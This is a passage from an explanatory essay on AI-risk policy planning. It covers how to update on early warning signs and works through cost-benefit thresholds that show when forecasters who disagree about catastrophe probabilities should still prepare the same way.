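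The second claim measures the pace of progress because the amount of work AI does can be misleading. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, but the RAND review points out that companies might need more automation just to keep up their current pace. An outside evaluator is also important. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

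An early sign is useful only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the sign for the first claim has a 90% chance of appearing by June 2027 if the claim will come true, and 40% if it won't. If the sign appears, the probability of the claim rises from 60% to 77%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 20%, and the planner should consider spending the money on something else. A planner who ignores missing signs will become more alarmed when signs appear but never less alarmed when they don't.

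The three claims aren't independent, since a system that can do a month's research alone would make the other two more likely.

The RAND review recommends choosing concrete signs in advance but not letting them trigger automatic responses. AI systems have already passed many tests that once seemed remarkable, and no single result changed policy much. People also argue about what a result means. A reasonable compromise is to automate actions that take few resources and can be reversed, such as the testers' access in the table. For actions that take many resources, the sign could trigger a deadline by which a named official must either act or publish reasons for not acting.

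### When disagreement matters

Planners can act even when forecasters disagree. Suppose preparing costs 1, a disaster would cost 200, and preparation would prevent a quarter of that loss, or 50. On average, preparation saves 50 times the probability of disaster, so it is worth the cost when that probability is above 2%.

| Forecaster's probability | Average saving | Saving minus cost | Prepare? |
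|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | +19 | Yes |
| 5% | 2.5 | +1.5 | Yes |
| 3% | 1.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| 0.4% | 0.2 | −0.8 | No |

Two forecasters should act differently when the threshold for preparing falls between their estimates. The forecasters at 5% and 40% should both prepare, despite their very different views of the world, while those at 0.4% and 3% should act differently even though their estimates are much closer. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and the median expert gave it a 6% chance, so a threshold of 2% would fall between them.

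Research is most valuable when forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose a planner thinks the forecasters at 0.4% and 3% are equally likely to be right. The average, 1.7%, is below the threshold, so the planner shouldn't prepare. But a study that could show which forecaster was right would have a 50% chance of finding that preparation was worth 0.5 more than it cost. The study would therefore be worth up to 0.25, a quarter of the price of preparing. A study to decide between 5% and 40% would be worth nothing for this decision, because the planner would prepare either way.

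The same two forecasters could still disagree about a stronger measure. If it cost 10 and prevented another 50 of the loss, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of the loss were above 20%. They could therefore agree to pay for independent testing of AI models but disagree about halting development.

This rule depends on the size of the loss and the share that preparation would prevent, which are often as uncertain as the probability. If preparation prevented only a twentieth of the loss, the threshold would rise to 10%. The rule also gives equal weight to every unit of loss, although many people would pay more than the average saving to avoid a catastrophe that nobody could recover from. It leaves out other uses of the money and the option of waiting for a warning.

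It also assumes that preparing can do no harm beyond its cost. The RAND review notes that badly designed rules can hold back research and restrict AI tools that people use for defence. Such harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that never happened. If preparing for the wrong danger did 3 units of harm on average, the cost and harm together would come to 4 units. The threshold would then rise to 8%, and the forecasters at 5% and 40% would no longer agree.

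Some preparations lower the threshold because they are useful whether or not the disaster comes. Government staff who understand AI can also investigate fraud, buy software sensibly and respond to ordinary cyberattacks. If that work were worth 0.9, the net cost of preparing would be 0.1 and the threshold would fall to 0.2%, below even the most sceptical forecaster's estimate in the table.
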